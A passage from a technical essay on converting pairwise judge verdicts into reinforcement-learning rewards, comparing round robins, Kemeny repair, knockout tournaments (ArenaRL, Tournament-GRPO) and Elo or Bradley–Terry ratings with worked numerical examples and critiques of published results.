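In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues use a response's number of wins, multiplied by 0.1, as its reward, and call the method self-competitive ranking. As with anchors, they argue that win counts reflect how much responses differ in quality. This isn't true with a perfectly consistent judge, because neighbors in the ranking differ by one win however large the gap between them. It is partly true when the judge makes mistakes, because it makes more of them on pairs that are close in quality.

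Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 7, 7 and 3, and the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer collects many votes on each pair and can either count every vote or count only which response won the majority:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −1.69 |
| Share of all votes | 1.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1.64 |
| Majorities, if B narrowly beats C | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

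Vote shares give advantages close to those that the true strengths would give. Majorities give the right order but discard the evidence that B and C are equal and D is far behind. This favors counting every vote, at least if the judge's errors behave as the model assumes. However, in the closest experiment, from *RRC*, averaging probabilities did worse than majority voting, though that experiment compared each response with a single reference answer.

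### Repairing cycles with the Kemeny rule

Wang and colleagues use majorities and add a repair for cycles. Their target is the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 7–1 |
| B against C | 6–2 |
| C against A | 5–3 |
| A, B or C against D | 8–0 |

D clearly comes last. The order A, B, C contradicts eight votes: one for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A. The order C, A, B contradicts ten, and the other four orders contradict between 12 and 16. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, which places A above C even though C beat A 5–3.

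The code doesn't check every order. It uses a greedy method:

1. Take the undecided pair with the largest difference in votes and fix its order according to the majority.
2. Add everything that follows from the orders fixed so far. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. Repeat until every pair has an order, ignoring any majority that would create a cycle.
4. Reward each response according to how many others rank below it.

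In the example, the method first fixes the 8–0 results, then A over B, then B over C. This places A above C, so the method ignores the 5–3 majority for C over A.

The greedy method can miss the Kemeny ranking. Suppose X beats Y 8–0, Y beats both P and Q 7–1, and P and Q each beat X 7–1. The greedy method keeps the 8–0 result and overrules two 7–1 results, which contradicts 16 votes in these five pairs. Overruling only the 8–0 result would contradict 12. There is little reason to accept this error for small groups. Eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, and checking them all takes little compute compared with 28 calls to a reasoning judge.

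Here are the advantages for the vote counts above:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities, cycle left in place | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Kemeny ranking | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Share of all votes | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.71 |

B and C each received 15 of their 24 possible votes, so they have the same vote share, but the repair reinforces one and discourages the other.

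Wang and colleagues also trained policies without the repair. Including it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter models and 1.9 points with 8-billion-parameter models. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points. All these gains are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points before counting variation between training runs.

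The ablation also may not have tested leaving ties in place. In the published algorithm, the version without the repair sorts responses by their wins and bases each reward on the response's position in the sorted list, so responses with equal wins still get different rewards. If the experiments followed this algorithm, they compared two ways of forcing a strict order.

### Should a tie stay a tie?

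Suppose responses A, B and C really are equally good and D is worse. If the code keeps the three-way tie, A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.58 and D gets −1.73, a gap of 2.31. If it puts A, B and C in an arbitrary order, their advantages average 0.45 and D gets −1.34, a gap of 1.79. The arbitrary order shrinks the gap, which reflects the only real difference in quality, by over a fifth. It also gives one of the three good responses a negative advantage, even though that response is as good as the other two.

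If the three responses do differ in quality and the judge got one verdict wrong, the repair can restore the true order, provided the wrong verdict had the narrowest majority. This requires several votes per pair, because with a single vote every margin is the same and the greedy method has no basis for choosing which verdict to overrule.

Vote counts help distinguish these cases. When two responses are evenly matched, eight votes split 5–3 either way 44% of the time and 4–4 another 27%, so a 5–3 result is weak evidence of a difference. Treating it as a tie, with half a win for each response, gives A, B, C and D advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. This breaks the cycle, and the order of A and C no longer depends on a narrow vote between them.

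In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide the group into random pairs and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they drop both responses from the update. This takes only $m$ judge calls and keeps many near-random verdicts out of training. But each response is compared with just one other, so the second-best response in the group gets a negative reward if it is paired with the best.

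### The theoretical case for win rates

When preferences contain real cycles, no ranking is correct, so a theory of win rates needs a different goal. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from the theory of voting. A minimax winner is a policy $\pi^\star$ that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$P(\pi^\star \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

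In the cycle of A, B and C, this policy writes each response a third of the time. Any response the opponent picks from the three beats one, loses to another and ties with itself. Such a policy always exists, even when no single response beats all others.

Self-Play Preference Optimization rewards each response with its win rate against samples from the current policy. In a round robin, those samples are the other responses in the group. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the policy currently produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The expected win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C, so training shifts the policy toward C, which beats the response it produces most often. A scalar reward model would have to rank one of the three first and would keep pushing the policy toward it.

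The proof assumes that swapping the two responses exactly reverses the preference. Position bias violates this assumption unless the code randomizes or balances the order. The proof also assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is itself allowed, and that the learning algorithm has no regret, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Even then, the main guarantee covers the average of all policies during training, not the last policy, which developers normally keep. In the example, once C becomes common, B starts to win more often, then A, then C again. The policy can keep circling the minimax winner without settling there. When Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences about where it should end up, its position traced circles over the course of training, matching the minimax winner only on average. They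 mention a variant of the learning algorithm whose last policy also converges.

In theory, the method converges quickly to a response that beats every other by a clear margin, so allowing for cycles does little harm when there are none. The experiments covered simple choices and simulated control tasks, not language models. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the preferences, the method matched a learned reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out errors over many comparisons. This sensitivity to noise is a concern for reasoning judges, whose cycles seem to come mostly from noise and position bias.

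*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed what GRPO does when each response's reward depends on the rest of the group. GRPO trains each response to beat the others in its group, even though the average win rate can't rise. This is the purpose of a win-rate reward, but it is harmful when the reward is meant to make the group diverse.

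They also prove that this part of the update generally isn't the gradient of any objective, so training on win rates doesn't necessarily maximize anything. It can still improve the policy. A response that beats all the others always has an expected win rate above one half, so training keeps making it more likely.

When a developer combines win rates with another reward, GRPO gives the win rates slightly more weight. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes each response's own reward, and this slightly reduces the weight of an ordinary reward. The mean win rate is constant, so subtracting it doesn't reduce the weight of win rates. In a group of eight, without division by the standard deviation, win rates count 8/7 as much as an ordinary reward, or about 14% more.

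### SERL: a policy that judges its own responses

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both policy and judge, and compares its responses in a round robin. The model writes four responses to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgments. Each response's reward is its wins divided by all 24 judgments, so the mean reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5, a difference that GRPO cancels.

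*SERL* names its scoring after Copeland's voting method, which counts how many opponents each candidate beats by a majority. But *SERL* counts every individual judgment, so its scores are vote shares, which are closer to a Borda count. Vote shares keep some information about the margin of each win that majority voting would discard.

A length rule then changes the reward so that a win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and counts for more if the winner is shorter. Without this rule, summaries grew to over 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, while with it they stayed around 600. Applied literally, though, the rule gives zero reward to a response that is much longer or shorter than all the others, even if it wins every comparison. With the rule, the rewards also no longer have a fixed mean.

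The model receives a second reward for its judging: +1 for a verdict that agrees with the group's overall ranking and −1 for one that contradicts it. This encourages consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred a confident tone could earn full marks. In the results below, the length-controlled win rate is AlpacaEval 2's measure that adjusts for long answers:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
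|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.4% |
| Full method | 59.9% |
| Without the reward for judging | 54.5% |
| Without swapping the order | 54.0% |
| Without the reward for responses | 51.5% |

The judging reward seems to help, despite the risk. Without swapping the order of the responses, the judge became biased toward the second one, which erased most of the gain. This bias is a particular danger when the policy and judge share weights, because training changes the judge too. None of these versions replaces the win rate with another way of converting judgments into rewards, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the round robin.

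### Ranking the whole group in one call

A judge that reads all the responses together can replace the round robin with one call. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge for machine translation. It compares the candidate translations in writing, ranks them with ties allowed, and gives each one a score that follows the ranking. The ranking can't contain a cycle, and GRPO can use the scores directly.

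The training data consisted of about 18,800 groups of two to four translations, which Gemini-2.5-Pro had ranked and scored. Part of the judge's reward is the share of pairs it orders correctly, counting ties. The other part depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which training on verdicts ignores. For each pair, the judge earns 1 point if the difference between its scores matches the difference between the reference scores, 0.6 if it is off by one, 0.2 if off by two, and nothing otherwise. If its written ranking doesn't match its scores, the judge gets no reward.

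At 7 billion parameters, the group judge ordered 64.4% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 48.6% for a pointwise reasoning judge and 62.1% for a scalar reward model, both built on the same base model. On difficult translations with idioms and slang, the figures were 73.9%, 38.4% and 58.8%. The pointwise judge did worse than random guessing there partly because ties counted as errors, and pointwise judges often give several translations the top score. That test has only two candidates per group, so its large gain shows that comparing two responses helps, but not whether reading four at once does.

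Yang and colleagues then trained a translation policy with each of the three judges. On translations from English into seven other languages, an outside model rated the policy trained with the group judge at 83.9 out of 100, up from 65.7 before this training. The policies trained with the scalar reward model and the pointwise judge scored lower, at 64.9 and 8.2 respectively, because both tended to answer in English. All three judges were trained only on Chinese–English examples, so the comparison tests how well they handle unfamiliar languages as well as how they assign rewards.

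The main drawback is a limit on group size. The judge had seen at most four candidates at a time, so the policy sampled only four responses per prompt, and Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall in much larger groups. With four responses, one call replaces six, though longer prompts and judgments offset part of the saving. Errors are also harder to average out with a single call. In a round robin of eight, one wrong verdict changes two win counts by one each, whereas a judge that misunderstands the prompt when ranking a whole group can get every reward wrong. Repeating the call with the responses in a different order would reveal some of these errors but lose some of the savings.

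## Knockout tournaments

A knockout needs far fewer comparisons than a round robin because a response drops out as soon as it loses. The code pairs the responses at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go on to the next round until only one response, the champion, remains. If a round has an odd number of responses, one advances without a match.

Each comparison removes one response, so a group of $m$ responses takes $m-1$ comparisons in about $\log_2 m$ rounds. A group of eight takes seven comparisons in three rounds, while a round robin takes 28. However, the rounds have to run one after another, and a round robin can run all 28 comparisons at once.

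Developers use knockout tournaments to pick the best of several answers or to reward a policy during training. Picking the best answer only requires finding the champion, but training also requires a rule for rewarding the eliminated responses.

### Picking the best response

*Reward Reasoning Model* used knockouts for the first purpose. For each question, its judges chose among the same 32 candidate answers from PPE, which took 31 comparisons in five rounds. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge):

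| Judge | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model | 56.3 | 44.0 | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 46.3 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| RRM-7B | 82.0 | 49.2 | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| RRM-7B, five votes per match | 86.1 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| RRM-32B | 89.8 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| RRM-32B, five votes per match | 91.8 | 64.3 | 83.0 | 79.7 |

These gains come from the judge and the schedule together, since neither baseline used a knockout. The scalar model scored each answer separately, and GPT-4o was prompted to pick the best of a set. In a smaller experiment with eight answers per MATH question, taking the most common answer was right 86.8% of the time. RRM-32B with voting was right 90.4% of the time, close to the 91.7% that a perfect selector would have reached.

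In a knockout, the best response is eliminated if the judge gets one of its matches wrong. If the judge is right 80% of the time in every match, the best of eight responses wins all three of its matches with probability $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$. Asking the judge three times per match and taking the majority raises this to 72% if the errors are independent, but takes 21 calls instead of seven.

*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) proves that a knockout with enough repeated comparisons finds a nearly best item, and that the number of comparisons grows only linearly with the number of items. The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes. Under this assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.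 A judge with cyclic preferences violates it.

The matches should also be spread evenly among the responses. Another schedule with $m-1$ comparisons matches the current winner against each new response in turn. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves, for a special case, that playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player. With the same 80% judge and eight responses in random order, the best response would win only 42% of the time under this schedule, because it could need to win up to seven matches.

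Wrongly decided matches often do little harm when the goal is to find one good answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among eight answers. Several judges, each applying a different criterion, voted on each match. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the correct answer won 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and task. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would have to win three such matches in a row, which would happen in 48% to 79% of brackets. But most problems had several correct answers, so losing one early rarely mattered. Across five random draws, accuracy on any benchmark varied by at most 4.3 points.

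The losses were larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 answers to each question. At least one was correct on 28% of the questions, but the knockout picked a correct one on only 15%. Guan and Du attribute such failures to close votes that favored the wrong answer, and to bracket draws that matched a correct answer against another strong one early.

### Rewarding the responses that drop out

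The simplest rule for policy training is to reward each response with the number of matches it wins. In a group of eight, the champion has three wins, the losing finalist has two, the losing semifinalists have one each, and the other four have none. Whatever the quality of the responses, the advantages are 2.02 for the champion, 1.07 for the losing finalist, 0.12 for each losing semifinalist, and −0.83 for each of the other four.

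Half the group therefore gets the lowest reward, and that half can easily include good responses. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best response loses to the best one in the first round one time in seven. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best response loses its first match 20% of the time, and training then discourages it as strongly as the worst response. In a round robin, the best response gets a negative advantage only if it loses at least four of its seven comparisons, which happens about 3% of the time.

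Cycles cause another problem. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Four responses can be paired in three ways, and each draw produces a different champion:

| First round | Champion | Advantage of A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| B–D and A–C | B | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| C–D and A–B | C | 0.30 | −0.90 | 1.51 | −0.90 |

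The champion is always the response that met D in the first round. One of the other two gets the same advantage as D, which lost all its direct comparisons. The judge's preferences are identical in all three rows, so only the draw causes these differences.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) gives eliminated responses more distinct values. Its judge scores both responses in every match, and each response's final score is its average over the rounds it played. This can separate the four first-round losers, but scores from a pairwise prompt depend on the opponent, so a response that faced a strong opponent is at a disadvantage.

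### ArenaRL: seeding the bracket

Zhang and colleagues designed ArenaRL for agents, which are models that search and use other tools before answering. Their judge reads the reasoning and the tool calls as well as the final answer. The method tries to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds by ranking them roughly before the knockout starts:

1. The policy writes one greedy response and samples the other $m-1$ at random.
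2. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one. Every comparison uses both orders, and each response's two scores are added together.
3. The code ranks the sampled responses by these scores. The greedy response joins the ranking with its average score. This ranking gives the seeds.
4. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from the bottom, and so on. The bracket keeps the top two seeds apart until the final.
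5. The final ranking depends first on how far each response got. Among responses that lost in the same round, the one with the higher average score ranks higher.
6. Rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for the champion to 0 for the last response, and GRPO turns them into advantages.

The seeding and the knockout each take $m-1$ comparisons, for a total of $2m-2$. A group of eight takes 14 comparisons, or 28 judge calls, because the judge compares each pair in both orders. Any match involving the greedy response repeats a comparison from the seeding stage, so the code could save a few calls by reusing those results.

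Here is how the method handles the example with a cycle if C is the greedy response. Suppose the judge scores each response out of 10, so the two orders add up to at most 20:

| Response | Seeding score | Seed | Knockout | Final rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 17 | 1 | Beats D, then C | 1 | 1.34 |
| C | 16 (average) | 2 | Beats A, loses to B | 2 | 0.45 |
| A | 14 | 3 | Loses to C | 3 | −0.45 |
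| D | 6 | 4 | Loses to B | 4 | −1.34 |

A and D both lose in the first round, but A's higher scores put it third, so they no longer share the lowest tier. The cycle remains unresolved, because A would have beaten B but never meets it. The top seed, which is likely to be whichever response beats the greedy one, becomes champion because it is paired with D. If A had been the greedy response, C would probably have won. Seeding therefore replaces a random draw with one that depends on the greedy response.

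As with a strict round-robin ranking, the steps between rewards are equal, even though the judge scored D far below the other three.

### Five schedules on travel planning

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with this method and four other schedules:

- The anchor schedule stops after the seeding stage and uses the seed ranking as the final one.
- The Swiss system eliminates nobody. In each of about $\log_2 m$ rounds, responses with the same record meet. Ties in the number of wins go to the response whose opponents won more.
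- Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a response after its second loss.
- The round robin compares every pair and ranks responses by win rate.

All five schedules ended with the same equally spaced rewards. The test was Open-Travel, a benchmark of 250 travel-planning requests. Two judge models compared each answer with one from a strong commercial model, and the table shows how often the trained policy's answer won:

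| Schedule | Comparisons for a group of eight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within half a point of the round robin with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues say it estimates advantages almost as accurately, but they measure only how well the trained policies did, not how often each schedule's ranking agreed with the round robin's. A win rate near 32% on 250 requests has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three schedules is uncertain. By request type, the seeded knockout was 3.6 points ahead for finding nearby places and 6.4 points behind for planning routes.

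The schedule seems to matter even less for picking a single answer. Guan and Du found that double elimination beat an ordinary knockout by 2.3 points on one chess task with GPT-5.2 but did slightly worse on another.

Group size made a bigger difference than the schedule. The seeded knockout's win rate was 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. A seeded knockout of 16 takes 30 comparisons, only two more than a round robin of eight, yet its policy's win rate was 8.9 points higher. The policy has to write twice as many responses, which takes a lot of compute for agents, but this is still the best argument in these results for a schedule whose number of comparisons grows in proportion to group size.

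### ArenaRL against pointwise scores

The main experiments compared ArenaRL with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that clips the probability ratio for whole responses. Both baselines used pointwise scores from the same judge model, Qwen3-Max. ArenaRL used groups of 16 for travel and writing, and groups of eight for deep research, in which the agent searches the web and writes a report.

| Training | Travel, win rate | Deep research, win rate | Deep research, valid answers | Writing, average score |
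|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, pointwise | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The win rates for deep research count only valid answers. If failures counted as losses, ArenaRL would win about 64% of the time and GRPO about 4%. Much of this gain comes from ArenaRL finishing the task more often, because the other policies often ran out of context before they answered.

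These gains don't show how much the knockout itself contributed. The pointwise judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges that graded the travel and research tests, so a policy that had learned its preferences would have had an advantage. However, the judges' results agreed with human evaluations 73.9% of the time, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

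In tests on real data from the map service Amap, the main business metric for open-ended travel requests rose from 69% to 80%.

### Tournament-GRPO: repeating the knockout

*Tournament-GRPO* doesn't seed the bracket. Instead, it runs several knockouts on the same group, with a new random draw in every round, and adds up the results. A response earns one point for each match it wins. If $s_i$ is its total after all the knockouts, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, its reward is

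$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

Rescaling sets the best total to 1 and the worst to 0. GRPO would cancel this rescaling if the matches were the only source of reward, but the method adds another point for correct formatting, so the rescaling determines how much the matches count relative to formatting.

In a second version of the knockout, the judge reads four responses at once and picks two winners, until only two responses remain. With groups of eight, this takes three judge calls per knockout, compared with seven when each match is between two responses.

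The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter judge that followed a list of criteria for each question. The same judge graded the policies on DeepResearch Bench. Before training, the policy scored 32.1. The next table shows the scores after one and two passes through the training data:

| Knockouts per group | Matches of two, first pass | Second pass | Matches of four, first pass | Second pass |
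|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

A round robin with the same judge scored 46.3 after the first pass and 50.6 after the second. Five methods based on pointwise scores scored between 36.0 and 42.8 after the first pass. After the second, four of them scored between 32.1 and 41.2, and the fifth, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, scored 50.7.

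The abstract of *Tournament-GRPO* reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. This is the difference between the best score among the ten knockout settings after the second pass and the round robin's score, although GDPO scored slightly higher than the round robin. The best of ten results will look good partly by luck, especially when each comes from a single training run and scores fluctuate this much. Averaged over all ten settings, the knockouts scored 47.1 and 51.8, about one point more than the round robin each time.

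Four ordinary knockouts take 28 calls, the same as a round robin of eight. With the same number of calls, the two methods were level after the first pass, and the knockouts led by 4.5 points after the second.

The knockouts had a clearer lead under a different judge, Qwen3-30B. When it graded the policies from the first pass, those trained on one to four knockouts with matches of four scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. But on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, policies trained on one to four knockouts with matches of two averaged 51.6, compared with 51.7 for the round robin and 50.6 for the best pointwise method. The results support comparing responses over scoring them separately, but they are much weaker evidence that repeated knockouts beat a round robin.

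### What repetition buys

A logged example in *Tournament-GRPO* shows how unstable a single knockout can be. The policy wrote eight responses to a request for a research methodology, and the judge ran two knockouts, comparing two responses in each match. A champion earns three points per knockout, yet the highest total across both was three. The two knockouts must therefore have had different champions, and each champion must have lost its first match in the other knockout. Training on only one knockout would have strongly reinforced one of these responses and discouraged the other.

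Repeating the knockout with new draws reduces the effect of any one draw because each response meets different opponents. In the example with a cycle, running each of the three possible draws once gives A, B and C three points each and D none. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same as in a round robin. Adding up points over several knockouts also separates responses in the lowest tier, since few lose their first match every time.

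Repeating the knockout also averages out some of the judge's errors. A judge that is right 80% of the time eliminates the best response in the first round of one knockout 20% of the time, but it does so in all three of three knockouts less than 1% of the time, if the errors are independent. This judge ran at temperature zero, so it would mostly have given the same verdict if shown the same pair in the same order again. The new information comes from new pairs and new orders. Repetition doesn't remove errors that recur against every opponent, such as a preference for long reports.

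Even unlimited repetition doesn't turn a knockout into a round robin, however. Suppose eight responses have a clear order and the judge is always right. The best response wins three matches in every knockout, while the second-best averages 1.43 because it sometimes meets the best one early. The advantages, based on the average number of wins over all draws, are:

| Quality rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
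|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| Repeated knockouts | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

Repeated knockouts concentrate the reinforcement on the best response and distinguish less among the weak ones. This may partly explain why knockouts sometimes trained better policies than the round robin, although no experiment has tested this explanation. A developer who wants the round robin's spacing can rank the responses by total points and assign equally spaced rewards, as ArenaRL does.

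The DeepResearch Bench scores suggest that most of the benefit comes from the second knockout. Going from one knockout to two raised the score by 0.5 to 8.6 points, after both passes and with both match sizes. With more than two, the scores rose and fell without a clear pattern.

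## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings from a subset of comparisons

A knockout saves judge calls by dropping responses. With ratings, the judge instead compares only some of the pairs, and a statistical model estimates every response's strength from the results. Raw win rates wouldn't suffice because they aren't comparable when responses face different opponents.

Suppose A, B, C and D have true strengths of 8, 7, 7 and 3, and the judge compares only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. If its verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and it votes many times on each pair, the results are:

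| Response | Opponents | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from true strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and D | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| B | A and C | 0.38 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| C | B and D | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| D | A and C | 0.01 | −1.47 | −1.69 |

B and C are equally good, but training discourages B and reinforces C because B faced a stronger opponent (A) than C did (D). A Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes recovers the true strengths and gives the advantages in the last column. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate solutions, uses Bradley–Terry scores instead of win rates for this reason, since it compares each candidate with only four random others.

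### The Elo update

Elo ratings come from chess. Every player starts with the same rating, and each match moves the two players' ratings in opposite directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $E_A$ is A's expected result given the current ratings, and $S_A$ is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model in other units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of strength.

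The constant $K$ sets how far one result moves a rating. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, uses $K = 4$, which suits a model with thousands of matches. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses $K = 32$ for groups of responses.

Even with $K = 32$, one pass through a few matches hardly corrects for the strength of opponents. Beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating one rated 64 points higher earns only 19. The resulting ratings are therefore close to a plain count of wins minus losses.

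### The order of the matches

Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with everyone starting at 1500:

| After the match | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

Each response has one win and one loss, so the rating differences come only from the order of the matches. A won when it and its opponent had equal ratings, and lost after its own rating had risen, so the loss took away more points than the win had added. If the code had processed B's win over C first and A's win over B last, B would have had the lowest rating.

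The differences are tiny, but GRPO magnifies them by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of just these three responses, the advantages are −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72, so training strongly discourages A for no reason. The artifact matters much less when the group contains a real difference. If A, B and C each then beat a fourth response, D, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 0.55, 0.60, 0.58 and −1.73.

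Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense in chess because players' skills change. The responses in a group are fixed, so the order of comparisons should not affect their ratings.

Running through the same verdicts again doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues make up to 100 passes, stopping early if no update exceeds 0.01 points. In this cycle, every match keeps moving two ratings by about 17 points, so the updates never stop early. Every pass ends with A's loss, and A falls further behind until it trails B and C by about 17 points. Shuffling the matches and averaging over many orders would help, but fitting all the verdicts at once removes the problem.

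### The Bradley–Terry fit

A joint fit looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, it maximizes the log-likelihood

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{\text{verdicts}} \ln \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

The order of the verdicts can't affect this sum. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) explains that each Elo update is a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of a single match, with $K$ as the step size.

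At the maximum, every response has exactly as many wins as its strength predicts:

$$w_i = \sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins and $n_{ij}$ is how often $i$ and $j$ met. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark that uses such a fit, beating a strong opponent adds more to the score than beating a weak one. The equation gives a different picture. Two responses in the same fit with the same opponents and the same number of wins get the same strength, whichever opponents they beat. The correction depends on whom a response had to face.

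A standard way to solve the equations works with $\lambda_i = e^{s_i}$:

1. Set every $\lambda_i$ to 1.
2. Replace each $\lambda_i$ by $w_i \Big/ \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing, rescaling them so that their average stays at 1.
4. Use $s_i = \ln \lambda_i$ as the reward.

For the cycle of three, each response has one win and the sum in step 2 is $\frac12 + \frac12 = 1$, so every $\lambda_i$ stays at 1. Because the three strengths are equal, the group provides no training signal.

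### Responses that never win

Adding D, which loses to all three, breaks the procedure. D has no wins, so its $\lambda$ becomes 0 and its strength is minus infinity. The group mean is then minus infinity too, so GRPO can't compute any advantages.

The fitted strengths are finite only if, however the group is split in two, each part has at least one win over the other. When the judge gives one verdict per pair, this requires a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. An unmodified fit to single verdicts therefore fails whenever the verdicts contain no cycle.

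The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\frac{c}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which pulls every strength toward zero. With $c = 0.5$, A, B and C each have a strength of 0.37, and D has −1.11. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same as those from round-robin win rates.

The penalty has side effects. If $c$ is large, each strength is approximately

$$s_i \approx \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{2c}$$

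which ignores opponents again. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each of the four pairs counts as a single comparison with its average result. With $c = 0.5$, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 1.07, −0.04, 0.56 and −1.59. The false gap between B and C shrinks from about 1.1 to 0.6 but doesn't disappear. Collecting more votes per pair weakens the penalty's influence.

A response's fitted strength also depends on how many matches it plays. With the same penalty, a response that wins all three of its matches against opponents of strength zero gets a strength of 1.3, while one that wins all six gets 1.8. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a penalized fit to decide which versions of a program to develop further. It keeps only the ranking because the size of the scores varies with the number and layout of the comparisons. GRPO, however, uses the size of the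 scores, so each response should have about the same number of matches.

### Connected comparisons

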